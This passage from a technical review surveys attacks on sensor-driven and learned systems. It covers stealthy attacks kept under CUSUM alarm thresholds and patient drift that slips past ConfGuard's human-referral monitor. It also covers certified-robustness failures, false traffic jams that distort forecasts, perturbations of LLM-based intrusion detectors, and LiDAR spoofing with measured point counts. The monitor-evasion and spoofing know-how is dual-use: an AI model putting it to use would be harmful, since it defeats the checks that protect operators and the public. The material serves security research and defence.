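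A designer who only wants the error to stay finite needs less redundancy. Nakahira and Mo (2018), in *Attack-Resilient H2, H∞, and ℓ1 State Estimator*, prove that the sensors left after removing any 2s need not reveal the whole state, provided that any part they miss decays on its own, like the temperature of a component that always cools to room temperature. Their estimator also works through groups of sensors, and the number of groups grows quickly, from 3 for one corrupted sensor among three to 15,504 for five among twenty. Shoukry and his co-authors avoid most of this search with a logic solver, which was about ten times faster than the alternatives in simulations.

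### Where the number s comes from

The proofs take the number of corrupted sensors as given. *Secure State Estimation with Byzantine Sensors* (Ren, Mo and colleagues, 2019) formally assumes that the designer knows this number, and suggests that it might come from prior knowledge of each sensor's quality or express how much resilience the designer is willing to pay for. The second interpretation explains why someone buys three sensors instead of five, but it does not stop an attacker from corrupting two of the three. Shoukry and colleagues likewise assume a known upper bound. *Securing State Estimation Under Sensor and Actuator Attacks* (Showkatbakhsh, Shoukry and colleagues, 2019) extends the theory to attackers who also falsify control commands, and limits the attacker's power only by bounding the number of attacked channels.

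Like ε, s is an assumption, but engineers can examine it more easily. They can list the sensors, cables and processors in a car and ask what an attacker would have to reach to corrupt two sensors at once. They have no similar list for working out what an attacker would need to change a pixel value by 9/255.

Three sensors of the same model share their weaknesses, so a signal that produces a false reading in one will probably do the same in the other two if it reaches them. One transmitter could spoof every satellite navigation receiver on a vehicle. Shoukry and his co-authors list malicious software, manipulated network packets and spoofing as ways to corrupt readings. Malicious software on a processor that handles every reading could alter all of them. Under the theorem, this counts as p corrupted sensors, although the attacker broke into only one device.

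Identical sensors are still attractive because they make the estimator simple. For homogeneous sensors, Ren and his co-authors prove that a trimmed mean is optimal in the long run. This estimator averages each sensor's readings over time, discards the s highest and s lowest averages, and takes the mean of the rest. With three sensors and s = 1, the result is the middle value, which is 10.1 in the first temperature example and 50 in the second. The easiest way to get homogeneous sensors is to buy several of one model, but that is also when s = 1 is hardest to justify. Sensors that work on different physical principles make the assumption more plausible but require a more complicated estimator.

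The proofs also require the attacker to keep to the same sensors. Ren and colleagues warn that if the set of corrupted sensors changes over time, the estimators in this literature may stop working or produce arbitrarily large errors. Showkatbakhsh and colleagues consider a fixed set realistic when attacking another sensor takes a long time compared with the speed of the system. This assumption seems reasonable for an attacker who has to tap a cable, but less so for one who can move a laser from one camera to another.

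### How much a silent attacker can add

An alarm makes it possible to derive a limit on the attacker instead of assuming one. The detector uses a model to predict each sensor reading from earlier readings and the commands sent to the machine. The residual r is the difference between the reading and the prediction, and the simplest detector raises an alarm whenever |r| exceeds a threshold. An attacker who knows the threshold can keep |r| just below it indefinitely.

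A cumulative-sum detector, or CUSUM, also keeps track of small residuals. It starts with S = 0 and updates this number after each reading:

S ← max(0, S + |r| − δ).

It raises an alarm when S exceeds the threshold τ. The allowance δ keeps ordinary noise from building up to an alarm. The limit on an attacker who stays silent for T steps follows directly:

1. Each step changes S by at least |r| − δ, because taking the maximum with 0 can only make S larger.
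2. After T steps, S is therefore at least the sum of all |r| minus Tδ.
3. There has been no alarm, so S is at most τ.

The residuals therefore add up to at most τ + Tδ. With δ = 0.5, τ = 5 and T = 20, the limit is 5 + 20 × 0.5 = 15. An attacker can reach this limit with a first residual of 5.5, which raises S to 5, and 19 more residuals of 0.5, which keep it there, for a total of 5.5 + 9.5 = 15. The threshold τ matters most in a short attack. Over 2,000 steps the limit is 1,005, and τ contributes only 5 of that.

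For a single sensor, this is a budget on the ℓ1 norm of the residuals, the sum of their absolute values. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (Murguia and Ruths, 2017) analyses a version for several sensors, which adds up squared residuals after weighting them by their normal variation. The attacker may then corrupt every sensor, so the limit does not depend on s. The limit relies on the attacker wanting to avoid setting off the alarm and on someone responding to the alarm in time. An attacker who can do all the damage in one step can ignore the limit.

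### Silent attacks on a water-treatment plant

In *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016) tried such attacks on a room-sized water-treatment plant built for research. They first sent the controller crude false readings of the water's acidity, which the CUSUM detector caught. They then considered an attacker who knows the prediction model, the detector and its threshold, and adjusts every reading to avoid crossing that threshold. No detector catches this attacker, so the detection rate cannot be used to compare detectors. They instead measured how much damage the attacker could do per minute and compared this with the average time between false alarms.

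In the acidity experiment, a falsely high pH reading keeps an acid pump running. Below a pH of 5, the water damages filters, pipes and sensors. The silent attacker needed less than three minutes to bring the pH down to 5 with a linear prediction model, and more than five minutes with the most detailed nonlinear model. No model kept the pH above 5 indefinitely, as expected from a limit that grows with T.

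The result for a water tank was better. The controller closes the inlet when the sensor reports 0.8 metres, and the tank overflows at 1.1 metres, so an attacker has to hide a 0.3-metre difference. The researchers made 20 silent attacks that lasted 40 minutes on average. A detector that judged each reading separately prevented overflow only at thresholds that caused many false alarms. A CUSUM detector prevented it at a threshold that caused one false alarm every 170 minutes on average. The prediction model was also much better, because the water level follows from the inflow, the outflow and the area of the tank.

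This is good evidence that the CUSUM detector's memory helps, but weak evidence for the exact trade-off. The researchers counted false alarms during eight hours of normal operation, so a rate of one in 170 minutes corresponds to about three alarms. They also tested attacks of limited length. Most of the earlier work that Urbina and colleagues surveyed used detectors without memory.

### What false alarms cost the defender

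The designer cannot make δ and τ as small as they like. If δ is smaller than the average |r| in normal operation, S climbs until the alarm goes off, even without an attack. For normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, this average is about 0.8σ, so an allowance of 0.5 works only if σ is below about 0.63. An attacker who can set the readings exactly can use a residual of δ at every step without triggering the alarm, and this residual is at least as large as the average noise. Only a more precise sensor or a better prediction model can reduce this minimum.

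A lower τ also brings more false alarms. One every 170 minutes is about eight a day, which the operators of a water plant might be willing to check, but few people would accept a car that stops for a false alarm every three hours. The car's designer would have to raise τ or δ, which would also raise the attacker's limit.

Frequent false alarms also help the attacker hide. Suppose the attacker sets off alarms only as often as noise normally does, and the operators dismiss them. *Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks* (2017) reports that such attacks can push the system arbitrarily far from its proper state unless there are additional detection methods. One reason, in the case of the CUSUM rule, is that S returns to 0 after an alarm whether it had exceeded τ by 0.1 or by 1,000. The total of 15 in the example therefore applies only until an alarm occurs.

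Additional tests can restrict the attacker further. A residual of exactly 0.5 in the same direction at every step does not look like noise, and *Model-based Randomness Monitor for Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (2020) adds a detector for such patterns. The most damaging silent attack then has to mix residuals at the alarm limit with residuals of the opposite sign that are as close to zero as possible.

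### From small residuals to large errors

The alarm limits the residuals, not the perturbations, which are measured from the unattacked readings. The two can differ greatly. Suppose the true temperature stays at 20 degrees, there is no noise, and the model predicts that each reading will equal the previous one. The attacker reports 25.5, then raises the reading by 0.5 at each step, reaching 35 at step 20. The residuals are 5.5 once and 0.5 nineteen times, so they total 15 and the detector raises no alarm. The perturbations grow from 5.5 to 15 and total 205.

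If a neural network takes these 20 readings as its input, a certificate that covers every silent attack has to cover an ℓ1 norm of 205. If the prediction came from a source that the attacker cannot influence, the prediction would stay at 20 degrees. A certificate for an ℓ1 norm of 15 would then be enough, because any larger attack would set off the alarm.

The physics of the system can enlarge the error too. Let e be the difference between the true state and the controller's estimate of it. Leaving out noise, the equations of Murguia and Ruths imply that e develops as

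e ← Fe − Lr.

F describes how the system changes by itself from one step to the next, and L how strongly the estimator reacts to a residual. The attacker chooses r. Suppose the system has a single state variable and every residual pushes the error in the same direction by 0.5:

| F | Example | Error after 20 steps | Error after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | a warm component that cools towards room temperature | 4.4 | 5.0 |
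| 1.0 | the water level in a tank | 10 | 25 |
| 1.1 | a balancing robot that falls over without correction | 29 | 582 |

In the first system the error never exceeds 5, in the second it grows steadily and in the third it grows exponentially. For systems with several state variables, Murguia and Ruths find that the error under silent attacks stays bounded only if the spectral radius of the matrix F, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, is below 1. Once the balancing robot's error is 1, it grows to 6.7 within 20 steps even if the attacker stops producing residuals, so that every reading matches its prediction exactly.

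The same alarm settings can therefore be adequate for a heating system and nearly useless for a machine that needs constant balancing. The designer has to work out how much physical error the limit on residuals allows in each system, and in some systems that error has no finite limit.

### A limit on the model's output

A monitor can also limit the output of a neural network directly. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) applies this idea to maintenance. In its main experiments, a network estimates how many operating cycles a jet engine has left from a window of recent sensor readings, and an agent based on a large language model orders the work. The monitor uses a physical rule: an engine's remaining life never rises, and it falls by at most one cycle for each cycle of operation. The monitor projects earlier estimates forward and refers the case to a human planner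 if the new estimate differs from the projection by more than a threshold τ.

The paper proves that an attack which passes the monitor can shift the estimate by at most m + τ, where m is the distance from the unattacked estimate to the edge of what the rule allows before the tolerance τ is added. For example, suppose earlier estimates imply 100 remaining cycles, the unattacked estimate would be 103, and τ is 20. The lowest estimate that passes is 80, so the attacker can lower the estimate by at most 23 cycles. The bound applies to the estimate, and the sensor readings may change by any amount that keeps the estimate within it. This may be more useful to the operator than a bound on the readings, because the maintenance decision depends on the estimate. However, the operator does not see the unattacked estimate during an attack, so they can compute the limit of 80 but not the maximum shift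 of 23.

The researchers tested the monitor on simulated data from 100 engines. An attacker who knew all the thresholds and had a single attempt could trigger needless urgent maintenance in 4.6% of the windows from healthy engines. The figure was 52.9% with a monitor that only checked whether the estimate lay in a fixed plausible range. A statistical outlier detector stopped a fixed attack every time but failed in 50.4% of windows against an attacker who adapted to it.

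A patient attacker, who lowered the estimate a little in every window, did far better. This attacker succeeded in 63.8% of healthy windows, and the monitor referred none of the attacked engines to a human before the first harmful order. The monitor compares each new estimate with a history that includes every estimate it has passed, so the attacker's estimates shift the standard for later ones, just as the false temperatures shifted their own predictions. Four windows can be enough for the attack to succeed on an engine in good condition. The 63.8% is an upper bound because the researchers let this attacker place the estimate anywhere the allowed perturbations could move it.

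Stricter thresholds helped only a little. In a version with a shorter history, the designers raised the target share of normal windows referred to humans from 5% to 20%. This lowered τ from 18.2 to 10.8 cycles, but the patient attacker's success fell only from 86.8% to 77.5%. At an assumed $45 per referral, the added cost rose from $1.33 to $7.44 per decision. Checking estimates against a human inspection every 25 cycles helped more, reducing the attacker's success from 63.8% to 48.0%. With an inspection every 50 cycles, success was 65.5%, because the reference was out of date by then.

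The monitor also creates a new target, because an attacker who wanted to cause disruption could force it to refer 96.1% of cases to humans. Arunkumar and colleagues point out that such an attack is easy to notice, but offer no defence against it.

### Whether the prediction deserves trust

All these limits require a prediction that the attacker cannot manipulate. The maintenance system's designers assume that the attacker cannot alter the network, the calibration data or the monitor's code. In the water plant, the model predicts the pH from the commands to the acid pump, so an attacker who falsifies both the pH readings and the record of those commands can make the readings match the prediction. If engineers learn the model from recorded data, they also have to be sure that nobody was manipulating the sensors during the recording. An independent reference would help, such as a physical test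 of the sensor's signal or a comparison with a different kind of sensor.

The level of a tank follows from a few known flows, but nobody has a comparably exact model of a car camera's next video frame, in which the car's own motion changes almost every pixel. A designer could apply a CUSUM detector to a quantity computed from the frames, such as the distance to the vehicle ahead. This alarm could limit sudden errors in that distance, but it would not limit the change in any pixel, so the ε in the sign-recognition network's certificate would still be an assumption.

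## Computer experiments with attackers who exceed the assumed budget

A certificate guarantees almost nothing beyond its radius, but a certified network might still withstand most larger perturbations. Researchers have tested this by attacking models with perturbations that exceed the budget.

### Wrong labels with large certificates

In *Breaking certified defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) attacked the certificate as well as the label, which they say nobody had tried before. Their method, the Shadow Attack, does not limit the norm of the perturbation. It searches for a change that makes the classifier wrong, while penalising features people tend to notice, such as abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels or a shift in the colour balance. The resulting perturbations mostly lighten or darken parts of the picture smoothly, and they can be large in every norm.

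To get a certificate from a smoothed classifier, the attacker has to make most noisy copies of the altered image fall into the same wrong class. Ghiasi and colleagues therefore optimised each perturbation over 400 noisy copies. The less restricted of their two variants succeeded on every test image on which the classifier did not abstain. The mean certified radii were:

| Images | Noise level σ | Unaltered images | Attacked images |
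|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

On CIFAR-10, a monitor that rejected images with small certified radii would have rejected more unaltered images than attacked ones. Ghiasi and colleagues write that attacked images generally get larger radii on average, but in their ImageNet results this holds only at the lowest noise level. To save computing time, they tried only ten wrong classes on ImageNet, so a full search might have found larger radii.

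All these certificates were valid, since each original image lay outside the radius certified for its altered version.

Networks trained with interval bounds did no better. At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, they gave a certified wrong class to about 33% of attacked images and a certified right class to only 28% to 29% of unaltered images. For a budget of 2/255, the paper is inconsistent: the success rate of the attack is roughly 15% in the text, but the table implies about 50%. Ghiasi and colleagues claim that the changes look natural, but they support this with sample pictures and not with a test on people.

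*Breaking certified defenses* concerns attackers who go far beyond the certified radius, while *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) describes an attacker who tries to exceed it by as little as possible. This attacker reads the certified radius and uses it to guide the search. The method produced the smallest adversarial example 74% more often than comparable attacks and reduced the median perturbation by more than 10%. Cullen and colleagues later advised operators to hide certificates from outsiders, and these results give some idea of how much that would help.

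### Why a larger ε is not a safe remedy

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) showed in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* how certifying for a larger budget, the obvious response, can go wrong. They used MNIST, the only image benchmark on which networks had become robust to large perturbations, and looked for changes within the budget that turn one digit into another. Their program took a digit, such as an 8, and searched the training set for the most similar digit of another class, allowing small rotations and shifts. It then changed the 8 to look as much like that digit as the budget allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the budget.

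Forty people then labelled the results. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a digit other than the original:

| ℓ∞ budget | Altered by | Digits that changed for people |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | program | 21% |
| 0.3 | hand | 26% |
| 0.4 | program | 37% |
| 0.4 | hand | 88% |

One published network had a certified accuracy of 87% at a budget of 0.4. At that budget, it gave 96% of the program's images their original label, as its certificate would suggest, but its labels matched those the people gave on only 63%. On the digits altered by hand, the match was 12%. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed that the network would still label an image "3" after the image had become a 5. Mangal and colleagues assume in their theorem about populations of inputs that a change of up to ε never alters the correct label. On MNIST, this assumption fails at 0.4 and often at 0.3.

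Tramèr and colleagues found that networks trained against larger perturbations matched people's labels less often. On the program's successful attacks at 0.4, an undefended network matched people's labels 51% of the time, while the five robust networks matched them between 8% and 27% of the time.

If someone alters a frame on a car's data link, the sign on the road is still a stop sign, so a security engineer might want the network to keep the original label. But the network has no way to detect that the frame was altered, so it would also misread an unaltered image that looks the same. For example, a network that still reads an altered 3 as a 3 would misread a handwritten 5 that looks exactly like it. Tests on MNIST rarely reveal this error because the digits are centred and straightened, which leaves few such borderline cases among the test images. These cases are more likely with road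 signs in fog or half behind a branch.

This problem has mostly not arisen yet for photographs, because nobody can train networks that withstand such large perturbations. The perturbations are not enormous, though. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which an ℓ∞ change of 16/255, twice the budget in the road-sign example, made a cat look like a shower curtain, and other work in which a change of 25/255 reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10.

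### Measuring the threat by direction

A norm measures only how large a change is, not what it does to the picture. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a photograph of a rose hip and four changes to it, each with an ℓ∞ norm of 240/255. The picture still shows a rose hip after added noise, motion blur or a change of saturation, but after the fourth change it shows something else. Any ℓ∞ budget large enough to include the noise therefore also includes the fourth change.

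Their alternative, Projected Displacement, rates a perturbation of an image by how strongly it points toward any training image of another class. Noise has no particular direction, so it gets a low rating even when it is large. The set of perturbations below a given rating is convex, so researchers can easily adapt existing attack programs to it.

Tramèr and colleagues prove that building a distance measure that always agrees with people about which images belong together is as hard as building a perfect classifier, because one could use it to classify any image by finding the nearest labelled example. Projected Displacement uses the training data to approximate such a measure.

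It may well be a better description of what a classifier should ignore, but it does not limit an attacker, who can choose a perturbation with a high rating. A deployed system also cannot compute the rating without the reference input.

### False readings on a road network

Someone who controls a road sensor can make it report any value the hardware allows, so a small ε is an especially odd assumption in traffic forecasting. *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph-Based Traffic Forecasting* (Zhang, 2026) tested such an attacker. Earlier studies let the attacker change the readings of many sensors by up to ε each and measured the average error over the whole network. Zhang's attacker instead wants to distort the forecast for one stretch of road, for example to make a navigation service send drivers elsewhere.

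The experiments used five neural networks that forecast traffic from each sensor's recent readings and those of its neighbours on the road map. The three datasets were METR-LA, with speeds from 207 sensors; PEMS-BAY, with speeds from 325; and PeMS-D4, with vehicle counts from 307. The target was a connected stretch of road with five sensors.

A single absurd reading would be easy to spot, so the attack imitates a traffic jam. It pushes the forecast towards low speeds and avoids readings that change abruptly or differ much from neighbouring sensors' readings. To keep the false jam consistent, the attacker also alters the sensors next to the stretch of road, so the "few" sensors the attacker controls number more than five.

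The table gives the average error, in miles per hour, on the targeted stretch for PEMS-BAY. The defences are training on norm-bounded attacks, training on the imitation jam, and Zhang's detector added to a network trained on the imitation jam.

| Forecaster | No attack | Attack, no defence | Norm-bounded training | Training on this attack | With detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph WaveNet | 1.9 | 41.1 | 39.7 | 14.3 | 11.9 |
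| STGCN | 2.1 | 47.3 | 45.5 | 13.7 | 12.6 |
| DCRNN | 2.0 | 56.5 | 48.7 | 17.2 | 15.0 |
| STTN | 2.1 | 40.2 | 20.4 | 7.1 | 5.6 |
| STAGGCN | 2.1 | 76.4 | 72.0 | 34.2 | 27.1 |

Much of this damage does not show in the network average. For Graph WaveNet, the error on the stretch rises by 39 mph, but this adds only 0.6 mph to the average because the stretch has five of the 325 sensors. A milder, norm-bounded attack on the same five sensors raises their error from 1.9 to 6.1 mph, which adds less than 0.1 mph to the average.

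Zhang calls norm-bounded training nearly useless against the imitation jam, which is fair in most cases. The training reduced the error in ten of the 15 combinations of forecaster and dataset, usually by little, and increased it in the other five. STTN is an exception. On PeMS-D4, norm-bounded training cut its error from 36.9 to 13.6 vehicles per five minutes, a better result than either of the other defences achieved. Zhang argues that the training generally fails because a false jam is a valid input, and a network that learned to ignore it would also ignore real jams. Tramèr and colleagues found much the same with digits.

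A simple range check on the forecasts would catch some of the largest errors. On METR-LA, the undefended STAGGCN was wrong by 105 mph on average, which is possible only if it predicted negative speeds or speeds that no traffic reaches.

A milder example from PEMS-BAY is more worrying. Traffic was moving at 68 mph, and the attacker lowered the reported speed to about 59 mph, which looks like the start of ordinary congestion. Without a defense, the forecast was 31 mph, which would make a five-mile trip take 9.7 minutes instead of the actual 4.4. The network trained on this attack predicted 54 mph, or 5.6 minutes, and the detector raised this to 60 mph, or 5.0 minutes.

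### What the detector adds

The detector compares each sensor's reading with those of the sensors upstream and downstream, and checks how abruptly the reading changes. It gives each sensor a suspicion score between 0 and 1, and a small additional network passes this score to the forecaster, which can then rely less on suspicious sensors. Zhang trained the detector against an attacker who knows the whole system, including the detector.

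The detector did better than the strongest baseline, which was training on the imitation jam, in 13 of the 15 combinations. In the other two, both on METR-LA, it tied once and did slightly worse once. It also distinguished attacks from real slow traffic, flagging 62% to 100% of attacks but none of the slowest quarter of unattacked inputs. When the attacker also tried to keep the suspicion score low, the error for Graph WaveNet on PEMS-BAY rose only from 11.9 to 13.6 mph.

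That is a real improvement, but much of the error remains. With the detector, the error for Graph WaveNet is still six times what it is without an attack, and on METR-LA the detector reduces it only from 29.3 to 26.6 mph. The attacker can also do more damage than the main comparison suggests, because that comparison stopped the attack after 40 optimisation steps. When Zhang varied the number of steps from 10 to 80, the error with the detector in place rose from 5.1 to 23.8 mph.

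### Attacks that a defence has not seen in training

A defence that works only against the attack used in training is of limited use, since attackers can choose another. Even a slightly larger attack of the same kind can defeat it. Tramèr and colleagues note that an MNIST network trained against ℓ∞ perturbations of 0.3 has very little robustness at 0.4.

Zhang tested this by letting the attacker alter sensors further from the target than in training. The table shows the error on PEMS-BAY for STGCN, again in miles per hour:

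| Sensors altered around the stretch | Training on the narrow attack | With detector |
|---|---|---|
| direct neighbours, as in training | 13.7 | 12.6 |
| up to two steps away | 25.6 | 22.3 |
| up to three steps away | 34.8 | 32.8 |

Zhang concludes that detection generalises but training does not, and that detection's advantage grows as the attack moves away from what the defence has seen. The advantage grew steadily for Graph WaveNet on two datasets, but for STGCN it rose from 1.1 to 3.3 mph and then fell to 2.0. Both defences deteriorate badly as the attack widens. The detector uses neighbouring sensors as a reference, and a wider attack corrupts more of them. The test also only applies the same attack to a larger area, so it is weak evidence about attacks of a different kind.

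A change in the attacker's knowledge can matter as much as a change in reach. Li (2026), in *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance*, studied language models that read a description of a network connection and classify it as normal or as a type of attack. The system returns a set of labels that should contain the correct one 95% of the time. The guarantee of this method, called conformal prediction, requires the examples used to set the threshold to resemble later inputs.

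On CIC-IDS-2018, a benchmark of recorded network traffic, random changes to the features an attacker controls reduced this share from the intended 95% to 39%. Li restored it by setting the threshold on examples with the same kind of random changes, but the sets then contained an average of 4.2 of the five possible labels, too many to help an analyst much. Li then tested an attacker who tried 20 random changes per connection, each within the same limit as before, queried the model about each and kept the most damaging one. The share fell to about 87% for one language model and to between 76% and 79% for another.

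### Budgets that shift within a single study

Li limits each change to ε (0.15 or 0.30 on a normalised scale) and then applies a projection, which makes the altered record consistent again. For example, if the number of packets or the duration has changed, the projection recalculates the packets per second. Because the projection comes after the limit, the final changes may exceed ε.

The recalculated values can move by much more than ε. Suppose durations from 0 to 100 seconds and rates from 0 to 1,000 packets per second are both rescaled to between 0 and 1. If an attacker shortens a 100-packet connection from 10.1 seconds to 0.1 seconds, the rescaled duration changes by 0.1. The rate rises from about 10 to 1,000 packets per second, a rescaled change of 0.99. An attacker who stays within a budget of 0.15 can therefore produce a perturbation of 0.99 in the model's input. Li states that ε applies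 before the projection, so it does not limit the perturbation the model receives, but does not report how far the recalculated values moved.

In the same author's work on certificates, the budget changes its norm. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Li, 2026) assumes an attacker who can change each controllable feature by up to 0.05, which is an ℓ∞ budget. The certificates are in the ℓ2 norm, and the main comparisons use a radius of 0.05. With 14 controllable features, an attacker who changes all of them by 0.05 produces an ℓ2 norm of 0.187, nearly four times that radius. Li points this out and also reports how many connections the system classifies correctly with a large enough certificate:

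| Dataset and model | Certified at ℓ2 radius 0.05 | Radius needed for the attacker's budget | Certified at that radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS-2018, LLaMA3-8B | 76% | 0.187 | 69% |
| CIC-IDS-2018, Qwen3-8B | 68% | 0.187 | 55% |
| HIKARI-2021, LLaMA3-8B | 82% | 0.250 | 65% |
| HIKARI-2021, Qwen3-8B | 100% | 0.250 | 100% |

The loss is moderate here because 0.05 is the smallest of the three budgets in Li's threat model. The next budget, 0.15, would require a certified radius of 0.56 on CIC-IDS-2018. At the noise level used in the table, with 200 noisy copies per connection, no certified radius can exceed about 0.46, so no certificate would cover an attacker with that budget.

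These certificates also assume that only the directly controllable features change. Li's work on conformal prediction shows that features calculated from the controllable ones can change too. For example, packet rate depends on the number of packets, so a certificate that holds the rate fixed does not cover an attacker who changes the number of packets, however small the change.

Li's other remedy does not depend on the size of the perturbation. For RT-IoT2022, a benchmark of traffic from connected devices, Li removed every feature that the attacker controls and every feature that changed when the controllable ones did. In all 180 attack attempts, the language models received text identical to the original. Removing the features lowered accuracy on unattacked traffic by 7 to 14 percentage points.

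This comes close to enforcing a budget of zero only if the attacker cannot influence the remaining features, which is doubtful. One is the duration of the connection, which an attacker can lengthen by sending packets more slowly. Another is the number of packets the other side sends back, which may depend on what the attacker requests. The experiment never changed these features directly, so it could not have revealed the problem.

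### Which of these attackers exist

All these researchers altered stored data. The Shadow Attack edits pixel values directly, and Ghiasi and colleagues did not try to produce the same shading through a lens. Zhang cites laboratory work on false signals in electronic sensors to argue that the attack on road sensors is realistic, but did not try to falsify a real one, let alone all those around a stretch of road at once. Li warns that some of the altered connection records may not match any traffic a computer could send.

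The results show that if an attacker can set the readings of a stretch of road and its neighbours, they can badly distort the forecast, and training on norm-bounded attacks will usually not prevent it. Running the experiment on more models or datasets would make this conclusion more reliable, but a road authority would still not know whether anyone can set those readings or how much equipment it takes. That depends on what readings a physical signal can produce in a sensor, which researchers have to measure on the hardware.

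## Bench measurements of what attackers can do to real sensors

LiDAR makes a good main case because the attacker's budget can be a simple count of the false points they manage to add to the sensor's point cloud. A point cloud is the set of positions where the sensor's laser pulses met an object. Norms matter little here because, as Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020) point out in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, people do not look at point clouds, so attackers have no reason to keep their changes invisible. Their equipment limits them instead, and researchers can test it on a bench.

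### How a foreign pulse becomes a point

A LiDAR sends out a short laser pulse and waits for the reflection. If the pulse leaves at time τ₀ and the reflection arrives at τ₁, the distance to the object is

R = c(τ₁ − τ₀)/2,

where c is the speed of light. The division by 2 accounts for the way there and back. An echo from 10 metres away arrives after about 67 nanoseconds (billionths of a second), and an error of one nanosecond moves the point by 15 centimetres.

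A LiDAR receiver registers light of the right wavelength from any source. Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, attacked the VLP-16, a rotating LiDAR with 16 lasers. After each pulse, the sensor accepts echoes for about 667 nanoseconds, the time light takes to travel 100 metres and back. If an attacker's pulse arrives in this window and is stronger than the real echo, the sensor calculates the distance from the false pulse. It determines the direction from the position of its own laser, so each false point lies along a real beam.

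Timing also limits the attacker. An attacker 20 metres from the sensor who waits for a pulse before firing back can only create points at 20 metres or more, because the light needs time to reach them and return. To fake a nearer object, they have to predict the pulse and fire before it arrives. This is possible with the VLP-16 because it fires its lasers in a fixed order at fixed intervals.

### From 10 false points to 200

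According to Cao and colleagues, an attack that Shin and colleagues published in 2017 could add at most 10 points, all in one horizontal line. With a faster laser and a lens, Cao and colleagues added about 100 points across 8 degrees, 60 of which appeared reliably. They tried these points at many angles and in many shapes, but Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, never reported an obstacle. A real car just ahead covers about 15 degrees and produces about 2,000 points.

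They therefore searched for arrangements of points that Apollo's neural network would mistake for an obstacle about five metres ahead, and found them in around 75% of cases. They did this part on a computer, adding the points to recorded road data. They set the attacker's limit at 60 points but noted that they had chosen fairly accessible devices and that more advanced equipment could raise it.

A year later, Sun and colleagues used a better lens and a more accurate timing circuit to raise the number of points an attacker could add. They could reliably add 200 points across 10 degrees, and they adopted 200 as the attacker's limit, explaining that it came from their hardware. They also found that so few points were enough because detectors have learned to recognise distant or half-hidden cars, which produce few points, and do not check whether a car close to the sensor should produce more.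 In one case, they moved 38 points from a half-hidden car to six metres ahead of the sensor and fooled all three tested detectors. With more than 60 points, the attack succeeded over 80% of the time, and the attacker needed no knowledge of the network.

The figure of 200 points then became the standard threat model, according to Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*. Later studies adopted it and also assumed that the attacker can arrange the points in any pattern chosen in advance. Nobody had systematically measured how well an attacker can control the pattern. Sun and colleagues had produced only two controlled patterns with real hardware, one of 140 points and one of 47, and had simulated the rest.

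### Defences that relied on the gap

If an attacker can fake only 200 points and a real car ahead produces 2,000, a car made of very few points is probably fake. Sun and colleagues based two defences on this difference. The first, CARLO, checks the space in and behind each detected car. A real car blocks the beams that hit it, so few points should appear behind it, but most beams pass through a fake car of 200 points to whatever is behind. At 200 points, CARLO reduced the attack's success rate from over 95% to below 9.5%. At most 0.5% of the objects it rejected were real vehicles, all at least 40 metres away. The second defence, SVF, retrains the detector to use the view from the sensor's position, where the gaps in a fake car are more obvious. It reduced the attack's success rate to below 4.5%.

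Sun and colleagues describe the rule behind CARLO, which relies on solid objects blocking light, as a physical invariant that is "highly difficult, if not impossible" for attackers to break. But a fake car violates this rule only when the attacker has too few points to fill it in. Sun and colleagues acknowledge this limitation: if an attacker could add around 1,500 points in the right places, no model-level check could expose the fake, and the car should brake.

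Sato and colleagues passed that number three years later. With a better-aligned beam and more precise timing, they added between 6,131 and 6,575 points to the VLP-16's output indoors and between 6,514 and 7,950 outdoors, at distances from 2 to 10 metres. At 600 revolutions per minute, this sensor takes about 28,900 measurements per turn, so the attacker controlled more than a fifth of them. A nearby car covers 15 degrees, which contain only about 1,200 measurements. An attacker can set all of these to draw a complete car without exploiting any weakness in the neural network.

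The gap had also been narrower than it looked, because the two counts came from different sensors. Sun and colleagues measured their 200 points on a VLP-16, which has 16 lasers. The 2,000 points for a real car came from KITTI, a public collection of road recordings made with a 64-laser LiDAR. A VLP-16 would have recorded far fewer than 2,000 points from the same car.

CARLO can still reject a sparse fake, but a complete one appears to stop the beams just as a real car does. The defence therefore forces the attacker to use better equipment, but it does not protect a VLP-16 against someone who has it.

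Another apparent limit may also have come from the equipment. An earlier team had added as many as about 4,000 points indoors but fewer than 1,800 outdoors, and attributed the difference to the lighting. Sato and colleagues added more points outdoors than indoors, and suspect that the earlier team's beam had spread out too much. Their own evidence on daylight is thin, though, because they report an outdoor light level of 70 lux. Unless that is a misprint, it is closer to the light in a dim room than on a sunny street.

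### Control over the pattern on one sensor only

Sato and colleagues studied nine LiDAR models and report how many points they could add on seven of them:

| LiDAR | False points | Relevant feature |
|---|---|---|
| VLP-16 | 6,523 | none |
| VLP-32c | 9,711 | fires two lasers at once |
| Helios | 3,203 | randomised timing |
| Horizon | 19,182 | randomised timing |
| RealSense L515 | 321 | randomised timing |
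| OS1-32 | 28 | randomised timing, unusual wavelength |
| XT32 | 113 | pulse fingerprinting |

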